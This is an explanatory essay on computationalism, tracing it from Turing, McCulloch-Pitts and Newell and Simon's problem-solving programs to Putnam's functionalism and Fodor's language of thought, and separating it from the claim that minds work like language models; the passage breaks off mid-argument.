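# Computationalism: the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation, and why it does not make the mind a language model

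## Three claims about the mind and computation

Computationalism, or the computational theory of mind, is the view that the mind is a computing system. On this view, planning a trip, recognising a face or understanding a sentence consists of computations that the brain carries out. Marcin Miłkowski, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, describes computationalism as the main working hypothesis of cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind.

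The idea is older than the electronic computer. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes identified reasoning with adding and subtracting, and Leibniz designed a device that would reason by recombining simple signs. Neither had an exact account of what computing is, which the British mathematician Alan Turing supplied in 1936. According to *The Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo and Piccinini, 2023), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts were the first to link his account explicitly to the study of the mind, in 1943. By the 1960s and 1970s, computationalism was close to orthodoxy. It has since had serious rivals and split into versions that disagree about what sort of computing goes on in the head.

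Three claims in this area sound alike and need separate names:

- *Computationalism* is the general claim that the mind is literally a computing system, whatever kind of computing it does.
- *Classical computationalism* is the narrower claim that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, where the structure of the symbols determines which operations apply.
- The *resemblance claim* holds that human thought works as a large language model does, in its representations, its operations or its way of learning. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. ChatGPT runs on such a model.

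### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem. The school method for long multiplication is an algorithm because anyone who follows the steps gets the right answer, and following them takes no ingenuity. Turing wanted to show that some problems have no algorithm, including the problem of deciding, for every formula of elementary logic, whether it is a theorem. For that he needed a definition of "procedure" precise enough to use in a proof. He developed one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) by reducing what a person does when calculating on paper to its simplest steps.

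The result is the Turing machine, an imaginary device. It has a *tape*, an endless strip of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol from a finite alphabet. A *scanner* reads one square at a time and can write a symbol there, erase one, or move to a neighbouring square. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal *states*. Its next action depends only on its current state and the symbol under the scanner, and the *machine table*, a finite list of rules, gives the action for each combination.

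Colombo and Piccinini's example needs three rules and, apart from halting, a single state:

| Symbol under the scanner | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | go on to the next square |
| 1 | 0 | go on to the next square |
| blank | nothing | halt |

The tape starts as 0 1 1, with the scanner at the 0. The first rule applies, so the machine writes 1 and moves to the next square, leaving 1 1 1 on the tape. The scanner is now at a 1, so the second rule applies and the tape becomes 1 0 1. The same rule applies to the last 1, and the tape becomes 1 0 0. The next square is blank, so the machine halts. It has turned every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, and it would do the same for a string of any length.

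This machine needs only one state. The first example in Turing's paper needs more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a version simplified to two. The machine starts on an empty tape and prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end. In state A it prints 0, moves right and switches to state B; in state B it prints 1, moves right and switches back to A. The scanned square is always blank, so only the state determines which digit comes next. The state serves as a memory of the last digit printed.

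Turing argued that some Turing machine can carry out any symbolic procedure that a person can carry out by rote, and almost everyone who has worked on the question since has agreed. He also described a *universal* machine, which reads the table of any other machine, written in code on its own tape, and then behaves as that machine would. A personal computer is roughly a universal machine with limited memory, which is why the same laptop can run a chess program and a tax program. Most Turing machines are not universal. The digit-flipper can't be programmed to do anything but flip digits, yet it still computes.

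### A literal claim, and a smaller one than it sounds

People often call computationalism "the computer metaphor". Michael Rescorla argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* that the phrase is misleading in two ways.

Computationalists hold that the mind is literally a computing system, in the sense in which a pocket calculator is one. This is a stronger claim than that psychologists can simulate thinking on a computer. Meteorologists simulate storms without concluding that the sky computes. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) draws the same distinction between a mind that computes and a mind that a computer can model. Colombo and Piccinini caution that when Turing showed that machines can mimic logical inference, it did not follow that people infer in the same mechanical way, which needs a separate argument. Computationalists accept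 that brains and computer chips are physically different, but they think the two share a deeper likeness, since the same abstract machine could be built from chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers.

If the mind literally computes, the theory needs an account of what makes a physical thing a computer. Under a loose enough description, the changing states of a wall or a bucket of water could be labeled as the steps of some calculation. If that were sufficient, "the mind computes" would be true but trivial. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes two recent ways to avoid this problem. On semantic accounts, only a system that handles representations can compute, which excludes the wall because its states are not about anything. On mechanistic accounts, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts work together to manipulate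 some physical property according to a step-by-step procedure. In a brain, that property might be the rate or timing of nerve impulses. Philosophers have not settled on one of these accounts, and the choice matters because on a semantic account a brain without representations would not compute at all.

The word "computer" in "computer metaphor" is also misleading, because it suggests a general-purpose machine that can be loaded with programs. Critics are probably right that the brain is no such machine, but computationalists need not say that it is, and usually don't. The digit-flipper computes without being one. Computationalists also don't suppose that the mind has an infinite tape or must take one step at a time. Even theorists who stay close to Turing allow a finite memory, direct access to stored items, many operations at once, and transitions that depend partly on chance.

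### Neural networks

Some computing systems, such as neural networks, have no tape or table of rules. A neural network consists of simple *units* joined by connections. Each unit has a numerical *activation*, and each connection has a numerical *weight* that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adding the results, and applying a fixed function to the total.

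Suppose a unit receives activations of 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.8 and −0.4. Its total input is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If its function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, its activation is 0.6. A network repeats this calculation as activation spreads from input units through hidden units to output units.

The network learns by changing its weights. If the right answer in the example was 1, a learning algorithm compares that with 0.6 and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, perhaps from 0.8 to 0.84 and from −0.4 to −0.38. The same input now gives 0.65. After many small changes, over many examples, the network may do its task well, although nobody wrote down a rule for the task. In networks with several layers, the usual method is backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by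 layer, to calculate how each weight contributed.

Colombo and Piccinini define computing broadly enough to include neural networks. On their account, all computing operates on mathematically defined variables and uses some sort of algorithm, though perhaps not one a human clerk could follow, to produce outputs that stand in the right relation to the inputs. They call this *generic* computation, and computationalism in its most general form claims only that the mind computes in this sense. So someone who thinks the mind is a neural network, and nothing like a Turing machine, is still a computationalist. The programme of explaining cognition with such networks is called connectionism.

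### Levels of description

One system can have several true descriptions at different levels, so the fact that the brain is a network of neurons does not show that the mind is a neural network.

A chess program can be described at two levels. The *cognitive level* describes what the program's states represent. At this level, the program has a bishop on c4, has detected that the black knight is undefended, and is comparing two captures. The *implementation level* describes the machinery that realises those states. At this level, transistors on a chip switch between high and low voltage, and no single transistor stands for anything on the board. Running the program on a different chip changes the implementation-level description but not the cognitive-level one.

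*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, is the best-known defence of the classical theory against connectionism, and it relies heavily on this distinction. Fodor and Pylyshyn count a level of a system as cognitive if and only if the system's states at that level encode something about the world. The brain's wiring might therefore be a connectionist network even if the thoughts it realises are not organised like one. Likewise, large language models run on digital chips that manipulate 0s and 1s, but we can't infer from this whether the models themselves work on structured symbols.

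The vision scientist David Marr made a finer division in his 1982 book *Vision*, into three levels that have become standard. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

- The level of *computational theory* covers what the device computes and why: the register adds, because addition is the operation that fits our rules for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods makes no difference to the bill).
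- The level of *representation and algorithm* covers how it does so: perhaps with Arabic numerals, adding the smallest digits first and carrying.
- The level of *hardware implementation* covers what physically does the work: wires and transistors, or cogs.

A child who adds from right to left on paper may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, but on different hardware. Marr also mentions a machine, built from a children's wooden construction set, that plays perfect noughts and crosses.

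Marr's label for the top level, "computational theory", is misleading because it means an analysis of the task and has nothing special to do with computationalism. The claim that people think as language models do belongs mostly to the middle level, because it means that both produce a paragraph in a similar way, not just that both can write one. Marr pointed out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, so mistakes can be better evidence about the middle level than successes.

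### What "classical" and "symbol" mean

The word "classical" spread in the 1980s as a label for the symbolic tradition that connectionists were attacking, and writers have used it loosely ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind*, it mainly refers to the view that mental activity is Turing-style computation. Some writers add that the symbols have meanings, that they have parts that are themselves symbols, or that the mind shares the layout of a standard digital computer.

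Here, "symbol manipulation" is used in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, which involves two commitments. The first is that some mental representations are simple and others are built from simpler ones, and that the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. The thought that John loves Mary, for example, has a part that stands for John. The second is that mental processes apply to representations because of their form. An operation that takes anything of the form "P and Q" and yields P will work on "it is raining and it is cold", and equally on two twenty-word clauses joined by "and". The definition doesn't require explicit rules stored in the head. But Fodor and Pylyshyn did insist that the parts of a symbol structure correspond to real physical structures in the brain, and that those structures cause the behaviour.

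The word "symbol" is even more ambiguous. Miłkowski finds at least three uses. Some authors use it for whatever appears on a Turing machine's tape, others for physically distinguishable states that point to values, and others for word-like items in an inner language. Symbols in the tape sense, such as the 0s and 1s of the digit-flipper, need not stand for anything, and a neural network can be set up to handle them. In the sense that matters for the classical theory, a symbol is a physical pattern that can be stored, copied and combined with others, and that stands for something. Much of the argument over whether neural networks are "non-symbolic" depends on which sense the speaker has in mind.

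Even the meaning of "computationalism" varies. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* uses it only for the theory that the mind is a digital computer, and Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, associates it with the manipulation of symbols by formal rules. The broad sense is more useful because it includes the view that the mind computes, but not classically.

Language models have made the three claims easy to confuse, because systems that are clearly computers now talk much as people do. Colombo counts the success of such systems at language and reasoning tasks as one source of support for computationalism in general. Capraro suggests that fluent machine output tempts people to infer that machines and humans think in the same way, and that borrowed words such as "hallucination" and "training data" make the inference feel natural. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis directly.

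## 1936 to 1972: symbol-manipulating programs as theories of thinking

### Turing's clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing's machine is an idealised version of that person, and he justified its design by asking what a person can do while computing a number.

Turing began with a clerk writing symbols on squared paper. A strip one square wide would work as well, because the calculation doesn't depend on the second dimension. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. His next step depends on the symbols he is looking at and on what Turing called his "state of mind". He can take in only so many squares at a glance. Nobody sees immediately, for example, whether two very long rows of 9s are equally long. Turing assumed that the number of relevant states of mind is finite too. He then divided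 the work into steps too simple to divide further. In each step, the clerk changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may also change his state of mind. A machine with a tape, a scanner and a finite table of rules can carry out all of these steps.

"State of mind" sounds like something that only psychology could explain, so Turing gave a second version without it. The clerk can always stop and resume later if he leaves himself a written note of instructions for carrying on. If he does only one step at each sitting, the symbols in the note must contain everything that his state of mind used to contribute.

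Turing conceded that all such arguments are fundamentally appeals to intuition. They cover only someone following a fixed procedure with endless paper and patience. They don't explain how anyone discovers a proof, or decides what to try when there is no procedure to follow. They also don't show that a brain could be built to work this way.

### Neurons as logic gates

A neuron either fires or it doesn't, so McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated each firing as a proposition, such as "neuron 3 fires at time *t*", that is true or false. They assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses (the junctions where other neurons stimulate it) are active together, unless any inhibitory synapse is active. They also assumed that a signal takes one time step to cross a synapse and that the wiring never changes.

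Suppose that neuron C needs two active excitatory synapses in order to fire. Its wiring then determines which logical operation it performs on neurons A and B:

- *A or B*: A and B each have two synapses on C, so either is enough.
- *A and B*: each has only one synapse on C, so both must fire.
- *A and not B*: A has two excitatory synapses on C, and B has an inhibitory one.

Engineers now call such devices logic gates. By connecting them, McCulloch and Pitts could build a network for any of a large class of logical formulas. Their own example is an illusion: a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while a longer touch feels cold. In their network, the "warm" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. A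 brief touch therefore triggers only the "warm" neuron. (Read literally, the formula also gives a flash of warmth after a long touch ends, which they don't mention.)

Networks with loops can keep a signal circulating, which gives them a memory. McCulloch and Pitts argued that such networks, given a tape and scanners, can compute exactly the numbers that Turing machines can. They took this as a psychological justification of Turing's definition of computability. They also concluded that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic, a much bigger step that holds only as far as real neurons fit their assumptions. They knew that the assumptions were idealised. Learning makes lasting changes in the nervous system, and they could represent it only by substituting an imaginary network with fixed wiring. They wrote of this substitution that "neither of us conceives the formal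 equivalence to be a factual explanation".

Connectionism and the classical tradition both descend from the 1943 paper. Connectionists kept its networks of simple summing units and made the connections adjustable. The classical tradition kept the idea that thinking is a kind of logic a mechanism can carry out, but largely stopped modeling neurons.

### Lists

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw turned the classical idea into working psychology. They began working together at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell used computer simulation as his main tool for understanding the mind from the autumn of 1955 onward.

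They first needed a way to store thoughts in a computer. A computer's memory consists of numbered cells, and the number of a cell is its *address*. Programmers mostly used the cells for numbers, in arrangements fixed in advance. In list processing, which dates from 1956, a cell can contain a symbol together with the address of the next cell, and the symbol can itself be the address of another list. The logical expression "(P or Q) and R" might look like this:

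| Address | Symbol | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | and | 11 |
| 11 | *go to 20* | 12 |
| 12 | R | end |
| 20 | or | 21 |
| 21 | P | 22 |
| 22 | Q | end |

The list that starts at cell 10 joins "P or Q" to R with "and". Cell 11 holds only an address, which a program can follow to cell 20 to find the whole of "P or Q". This is what it means for one symbol to give access to another structure. If the program exchanges the contents of cells 21 and 22, the expression becomes "(Q or P) and R", although nothing in the first list has changed. The program can also link in spare cells, so that an expression grows or changes shape while the program runs.

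In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon recalled that colleagues found list processing strange and kept asking where the data were. The colleagues expected to arrive eventually at a list of plain numbers, but found only symbols that led to other symbols. On Newell and Simon's account, a Turing machine's 0s and 1s are inert marks, and symbols that stand for something entered computing only with lists. They later built a general hypothesis about intelligence on this idea. Lists mattered to the theory of thinking because they made "P or Q" a separate part of a larger expression, so a program could find, copy, test or replace it.

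### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist was the first program to use lists this way. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from a few axioms and tried to reach the theorem by permitted steps.

One of the easier theorems in *Principia* is "if P implies not-P, then not-P". The program searches its stored axioms and theorems for one with a similar shape and finds the axiom "if A or A, then A". It puts not-P in place of A, which gives "if not-P or not-P, then not-P". *Principia* defines "X implies Y" as "not-X or Y", so the program rewrites "not-P or not-P" as "P implies not-P", which completes the proof. When no substitution works, the program works backwards. To prove B, it looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and makes A its new problem.

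History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*, and that its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the original.

The Logic Theorist's makers cared more about how it found proofs than about how many it found. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article drawn from the last chapter of their book of the same name, Simon and Newell estimated that finding these proofs by brute force would have meant examining so many possibilities that their number would have hundreds or thousands of digits. The Logic Theorist typically searched about fifty branches for one of its harder proofs. It kept the search this small with *heuristics*, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success, and made almost no use of the computer's speed at arithmetic. *The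 Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 report on the program, likened its heuristics to those observed in people.

There was little evidence at that point that the program solved problems the way people do. Newell, Shaw and Simon had shown that reading, writing, storing, erasing and comparing patterns are enough to do something that takes thought in a person. Simon and Newell made clear that they had shown only sufficiency. A program explains human thinking only if it reaches the answer by the same process. They could point to broad similarities in process. For example, the order in which the program was given the problems affected its success much as it affects a person's, and the program broke problems into subproblems. They also acknowledged important differences.

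The method did have an advantage over older talk about the mind. American behaviourists distrusted explanations that appealed to hidden mental processes, because such processes could be as mysterious as the behaviour they were meant to explain. Simon and Newell agreed with the complaint but thought programming answered it: "A computer program containing magical instructions does not run". A program that runs may not be a true account of anyone's thinking, but it leaves no step of that account unexplained.

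### Means-ends analysis

With its next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), the team tried to separate a method of solving problems from knowledge of any one subject. Many of the program's ideas came from transcripts of people talking as they worked on problems. Its central method, which dates from 1957, was *means-ends analysis*. The program found a difference between the current situation and the goal, chose an operation that reduces differences of that kind, and applied it. If the operation didn't fit the situation, making it fit became a new goal.

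*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* illustrates this by tracing, goal by goal, a small logic problem in which GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. GPS compares the two. R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. For differences of position it has a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". The result is "(not-P implies Q) and R".
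2. It compares again. The right sides now match, but the left side has "implies" where the goal has "or". GPS tries a rule for changing the connecting word and finds that the rule does not apply to "implies". It could set itself the goal of making the rule fit, but this is no easier than the problem it came from, so GPS abandons it.
3. A different rule turns "not-A implies B" into "A or B". This one fits, and the result is "(P or Q) and R", the expression in the table of cells above.
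4. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. The swapping rule gives "(Q or P) and R", which is identical to the goal.

GPS never lists all the expressions it could reach. Each comparison picks out a few rules worth trying. But users have to tell GPS which rules go with which differences when they give it the problem. By 1971 Simon and Newell regarded means-ends analysis as a special case. It was prominent when people proved theorems, but in data from a wider range of tasks they had found other ways of getting useful information out of a problem.

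### Comparing a program with a person

To find out whether a program solved a problem by the same steps as a person, Newell and Simon asked people to talk continuously while solving it, and taped and transcribed what they said. The transcript is called a *think-aloud protocol*. They then wrote a program to go through the same steps, looked for places where it differed from the person, and revised it.

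Waterman and Newell's *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (1971) sets out the procedure for one person, called S3. The analyst cuts the transcript into short segments, each on a single topic, and then constructs four things.

The *problem space* is a small formal language for everything S3 can know about the task, together with the operators that produce new knowledge from old. In a simplified version, S3's space has seven kinds of statement, such as "D equals 5", and four operators, one of which works through a column of figures. The *problem behaviour graph* is a map of the session in which each point is a state of S3's knowledge and each line is the operator that led to the next state. The *production system* is the program, an ordered list of rules of the form "if this is known, do that". One of S3's rules is, roughly, "if something new is learned about a letter,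 find a column containing that letter and work on it". Running the rules gives a *trace*, the sequence of knowledge states the program passes through.

The analyst then compares the trace with the graph state by state to find where they differ. For instance, S3 went over the second column twice, but the short set of rules that Waterman and Newell print does not reproduce this. It would need further rules for when to process a column again.

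### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

S3 was working on a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and the sum has to come out right:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | O | N | A | L | D |
| G | E | R | A | L | D |
| **R** | **O** | **B** | **E** | **R** | **T** |

The solver is told that D is 5, which leaves nine letters for nine digits, or 362,880 possible assignments. Simon and Newell calculated that testing five a minute would take about a month, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less.

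They do it by working on the column that leaves the fewest choices. On the far right, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9, and this column must receive a carry and pass one on. In the second column from the right, L + L plus a carried 1 gives R, so R is odd. In the leftmost column, R is 5 + G + 1, so R is more than 5. Since R is odd and 9 is taken, R is 7 and G is 1. In the third column from the right, A + A plus any carry gives 9, so A is 4 and 1 was carried. L + L + 1 must therefore be 17, so L is 8. That leaves 6, 3 and 2 for N, B and O, and the sum is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

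Simon and Newell reported that all the successful solvers whose protocols they examined found the digits for the letters in approximately the same order: T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then N and B, then O. A problem solver that takes one step at a time, always chooses the most constrained column and makes no mistakes should find them in roughly that order.

It is good evidence that people use the most-constrained-column heuristic, but much weaker evidence about the machinery that carries the heuristic out, because the order comes largely from the arithmetic. Any system that tackled the columns this way, whether made of neurons or transistors, would arrive at T early and O late. Simon and Newell argued more generally that people adapt to the task, so their behaviour mostly reveals the structure of the task. They thought they could infer only that the underlying system works on one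 thing at a time, holds a few symbols in short-term memory, and takes seconds to store anything permanently. Otherwise, they wrote, it "might be almost anything".

Chess gave Simon and Newell better evidence, because chess players do something that the task does not require. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, return to the position they started from and then follow another line. A program called MATER, which kept a list of promising positions and went back to whichever looked best, appeared to be much more efficient. Simon and Newell explained the difference by proposing that people cannot keep such a list in mind. This limit on memory predicts the less efficient method, which could not be predicted from an analysis of chess alone.

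### What the programs left open

Simon and Newell had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks: chess, proofs in logic, and letter puzzles like this one. All three are highly structured and already expressed in symbols, so they suit a theory of symbol manipulation. Success on them is little evidence that the theory also explains how people recognise a face or follow a conversation.

The theory also doesn't explain how people come to have a problem space, only how they search it. Simon and Newell illustrated the gap with a knockout tennis tournament for 109 players, whose organisers want to pair the players so that they play as few matches as possible. Searching through all the possible draws would be hopeless. But each match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so every draw takes 108 matches. All the difficulty lies in seeing the problem that way, and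 Simon and Newell admitted that their answers about how people do this were fragmentary.

The psychologist John Anderson (1993) accepted means-ends analysis as a principal way in which human thought is organised, but argued that an inability to deal with variability and learning had stunted research in this tradition. Also, if an analyst writes the rules to fit S3's session and then checks them against the same session, a close match is weaker evidence for the rules than a successful prediction about someone new.

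The method also depends on trusting what people say about their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an influential critique of such reports. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have affected their choice. People seemed to be inventing plausible explanations for their choices.

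K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in a 1980 article and later in a book, *Protocol Analysis*. They distinguished thinking aloud from explaining a past choice, which requires people to reconstruct its causes and may well lead them to get those causes wrong. People who think aloud only voice what is already in short-term memory, such as "so R has to be odd", and do not have to know why the thought came. From their review of the experiments, Ericsson and Simon concluded that thinking aloud may slow people down but does not change the course of their thinking, whereas instructions to give reasons can change it. They also expected gaps in the reports, since a well-practised process may leave nothing in short-term memory to report.

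The reply works well for Newell and Simon's use of protocols, where a person's claim to have found R can be checked against what he writes down next. It justifies the points on the graph better than the lines between them, since people report the results they reach but seldom the operations that produced them. The reports are also in words, whatever form the thoughts took. When S3 says that R is 7, the program modelling him builds a symbol structure for that fact, but nobody can tell from the tape whether his brain does the same.

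## 1967 to 2000: Fodor's language of thought

While Newell and Simon studied the steps people take to solve problems, philosophers were arguing about what a mental state is. In 1967 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an answer based on Turing's machine, in a paper reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975).

### Pain as a state of a machine

Behaviourists held that being in pain is behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways. Brain-state theorists identified pain with a physical and chemical state of the brain, much as physicists identify temperature with the average energy of moving molecules. Putnam suggested that pain is a *functional state* of the whole organism, a state identified by its causes and effects.

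To make this precise he used a *probabilistic automaton*, which is a Turing machine with chance in its table and with sense organs and muscles in place of the tape. For each combination of state and sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the possible behaviours. The table for a very simple animal might include these rows:

| State | Input | Most likely behaviour | Most likely next state |
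|---|---|---|---|
| A | water nearby | drinks (90%) | B (90%) |
| A | no water | searches (80%) | A (99%) |
| B | water nearby | ignores it (95%) | B (70%) |

State A looks like thirst, and state B looks like having had enough to drink. The table doesn't specify whether A is a level of salt in the blood or a voltage in a robot.

Putnam's definition of pain was more elaborate. A creature can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, probably one that gives it preferences, an ability to learn and sensors that normally signal damage. It is in pain when those sensors send the relevant inputs. He added a clause to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature that feels pain. He also admitted that the claim that animals are probabilistic automata is empty, because everything is one under some description, so the content of his theory lies in which table a creature has.

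Putnam preferred this view to the brain-state theory because creatures with different physical make-ups can be in the same mental state, which philosophers now call *multiple realizability*. He assumed that octopuses feel pain, as mammals do. A brain-state theorist therefore has to find one physical state that mammal, reptile and octopus brains can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain would have to be capable of that state too. The theory is also meant to cover every mental state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, is one physical state in mammals and a different one in octopuses. The theorist could redefine hunger as "the mammal state or the octopus state", but Putnam thought this too contrived to take seriously.

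This is a conjecture about biology. Putnam had no measurements of octopus hunger, and he conceded that evolution sometimes produces nearly the same structure twice, as it did with the eyes of octopuses and mammals. He also argued that similar behaviour is at least a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, added evidence from humans, noting that right-handed people can develop language in the right hemisphere after early brain damage.

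### Why a list of states is not enough

Ned Block and Jerry Fodor agreed with Putnam that mental states are more abstract than brain states. But they doubted the simplest version of his idea, that each mental state corresponds to one state in a machine table.

An automaton is in only one state at a time, whereas a person can feel cold and think about lunch at the same moment. Machine tables also distinguish states too finely. Suppose one person is most likely to say "damn" after stubbing a toe, and another "darn". Their tables differ at that point, so the theory implies that they have different kinds of pain. The difference then spreads, because states that lead to different states are themselves different. If every state in a table can eventually lead to every other, two tables that don't match completely have no states in common.

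The objections that mattered most for Fodor's later theory concern thoughts with parts. A machine table lists a finite number of states, but a person who understands addition can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6 and so on. Nobody will get through them all, but Block and Fodor attribute this to limits of memory and lifespan, not to the way people represent arithmetic. A list also leaves out how thoughts are related. Believing that P is somehow part of believing that P and Q, but in a table these might be states 14 and 92, and nothing about being state 92 makes state 14 a part of it.

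The digit-flipping machine suggests a solution, since it handles endlessly many strings with only one state because the variety is on the tape. Block and Fodor made a similar distinction between a machine's table states and its *computational states*, which include any state we can describe in terms of its inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just proved a certain theorem. There is no limit to how many computational states a machine can have. Similarly, there is no limit to how many sentences speakers can build by repeatedly applying a fixed set of rules to a fixed vocabulary. Block and Fodor concluded that people almost certainly generate at least some of their mental states in the same way.

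### Sentences in the head

Fodor developed this idea in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. He combined Turing's account of computing with the older notion of a mental language, which William of Ockham had worked out systematically in about 1323.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains the theory with a character called Angie, who believes that David stole a candy bar. She might instead hope that he did, which would be a different attitude to the same content. On Fodor's account, Angie's brain contains an inner sentence that means that David stole a candy bar, and believing and hoping are different relations she can have to it. In general, a person believes that P if and only if they stand in the belief relation to an inner sentence that means that P.

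Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes. A sentence in the "belief box" serves as a premise in reasoning, while one in the "desire box" leads the person to try to make it true. The boxes stand for these roles and need not be places in the brain. Fodor held that thinking is a computation in which inner sentences cause other inner sentences.

The inner language isn't English or any other spoken language. Fodor thought that all humans share it and that nobody can observe it by introspection, so the words people "hear" while they think are not the language of thought. He argued that a child must already have it to learn a spoken language.

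The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Fodor's theory with a remark he had heard about a chess program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, but nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". Fodor replied that a system must represent the things it reasons about, such as positions on the board, but need not represent the rules it follows. He similarly limited his theory to beliefs that play an active part in someone's reasoning or action, which excludes beliefs that nobody has ever considered, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. This restriction is sensible, but it means we can't infer which sentences are in someone's head from an ordinary description of what they believe.

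### Functionalism and computationalism

Fodor used two theories that are easy to confuse: functionalism, a theory of what mental states are, and computationalism, a theory of how mental processes work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on its role in a system, not on its internal constitution.

Functionalism and computationalism do not imply each other. A functionalist could say that pain is whatever state normally results from damage and normally leads to avoidance, and that no computation happens in between, just as none happens between the trigger and the spring of a mousetrap. A computationalist could say that reasoning is computation but that pain is more than its role, because a state must also hurt to be pain.

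Putnam's hypothesis combined the two theories, but Fodor used them to explain different things. In his account, the role of an inner sentence determines whether it is a belief or a desire, and computation explains how one thought leads to the next. He and Block had made a similar distinction in 1972, when they wrote that even if organisms are probabilistic automata, this may have "very little or nothing to do with" what makes two mental states the same.

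Block and Fodor worried that a state might have all the causes and effects of pain and yet feel like nothing. Functionalism would count that state as pain, which they found unacceptable. If they were right, functionalism fails as a theory of pain, but the computational account of reasoning is unaffected.

### John loves Mary

The case for the language of thought relies on three properties, which one example can illustrate. Capitals here stand for inner symbols.

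The first commitment of the classical theory, usually called *compositionality*, is that the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. JOHN LOVES MARY and MARY LOVES JOHN have the same parts but different meanings, because the order determines who loves whom. The parts must be present whenever the whole is, and JOHN is the same symbol in both thoughts. This is what Fodor meant by *constituent structure*.

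*Productivity* is the capacity to form indefinitely many thoughts from finite means. Ten names and five verbs like LOVES are only 15 symbols, but they make 500 sentences, counting those that use the same name twice. If another rule allows one sentence inside another, as in MARY DOUBTS THAT JOHN LOVES MARY, the thinker can keep embedding sentences without end. A mind with one unstructured state per thought would need 500 states for the simple sentences alone, and no finite number would be enough for the rest.

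*Systematicity* means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think structurally related thoughts. If someone can think that John loves Mary, they can think that Mary loves John. Stored symbols explain this because anyone who has the first thought already has all the parts of the second and a way of combining them. They may still be unable to think that whales are mammals, which requires other symbols. A theory that treats the mind as a list of states might happen to include both thoughts about John and Mary, but it would not explain why the ability to think one comes with the ability to think the other.

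The argument from productivity depends on an idealisation, since nobody ever has more than finitely many thoughts. A sceptic can say that an infinite capacity that nobody ever fully exercises doesn't need explaining. The argument from systematicity avoids this problem because it concerns pairs of ordinary thoughts. It has critics too, including Johnson, who argued in 2004 that language, and probably thought, is not systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn had based their 1988 case against connectionism on productivity and systematicity, and in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (Fodor, 2000), Fodor called this explanation of the two properties "something like an unmitigated success".

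### How form can respect meaning

Productivity and systematicity support structured symbols but don't show that thinking is computation. For that, Fodor relied on the way computation can keep reasoning on track. Suppose that someone's belief box contains two sentences:

- IF IT IS RAINING THEN THE MATCH IS OFF
- IT IS RAINING

A mechanism that has no access to their meanings can work as follows:

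1. It finds a sentence that begins with IF.
2. It takes the string between IF and THEN, which here is IT IS RAINING.
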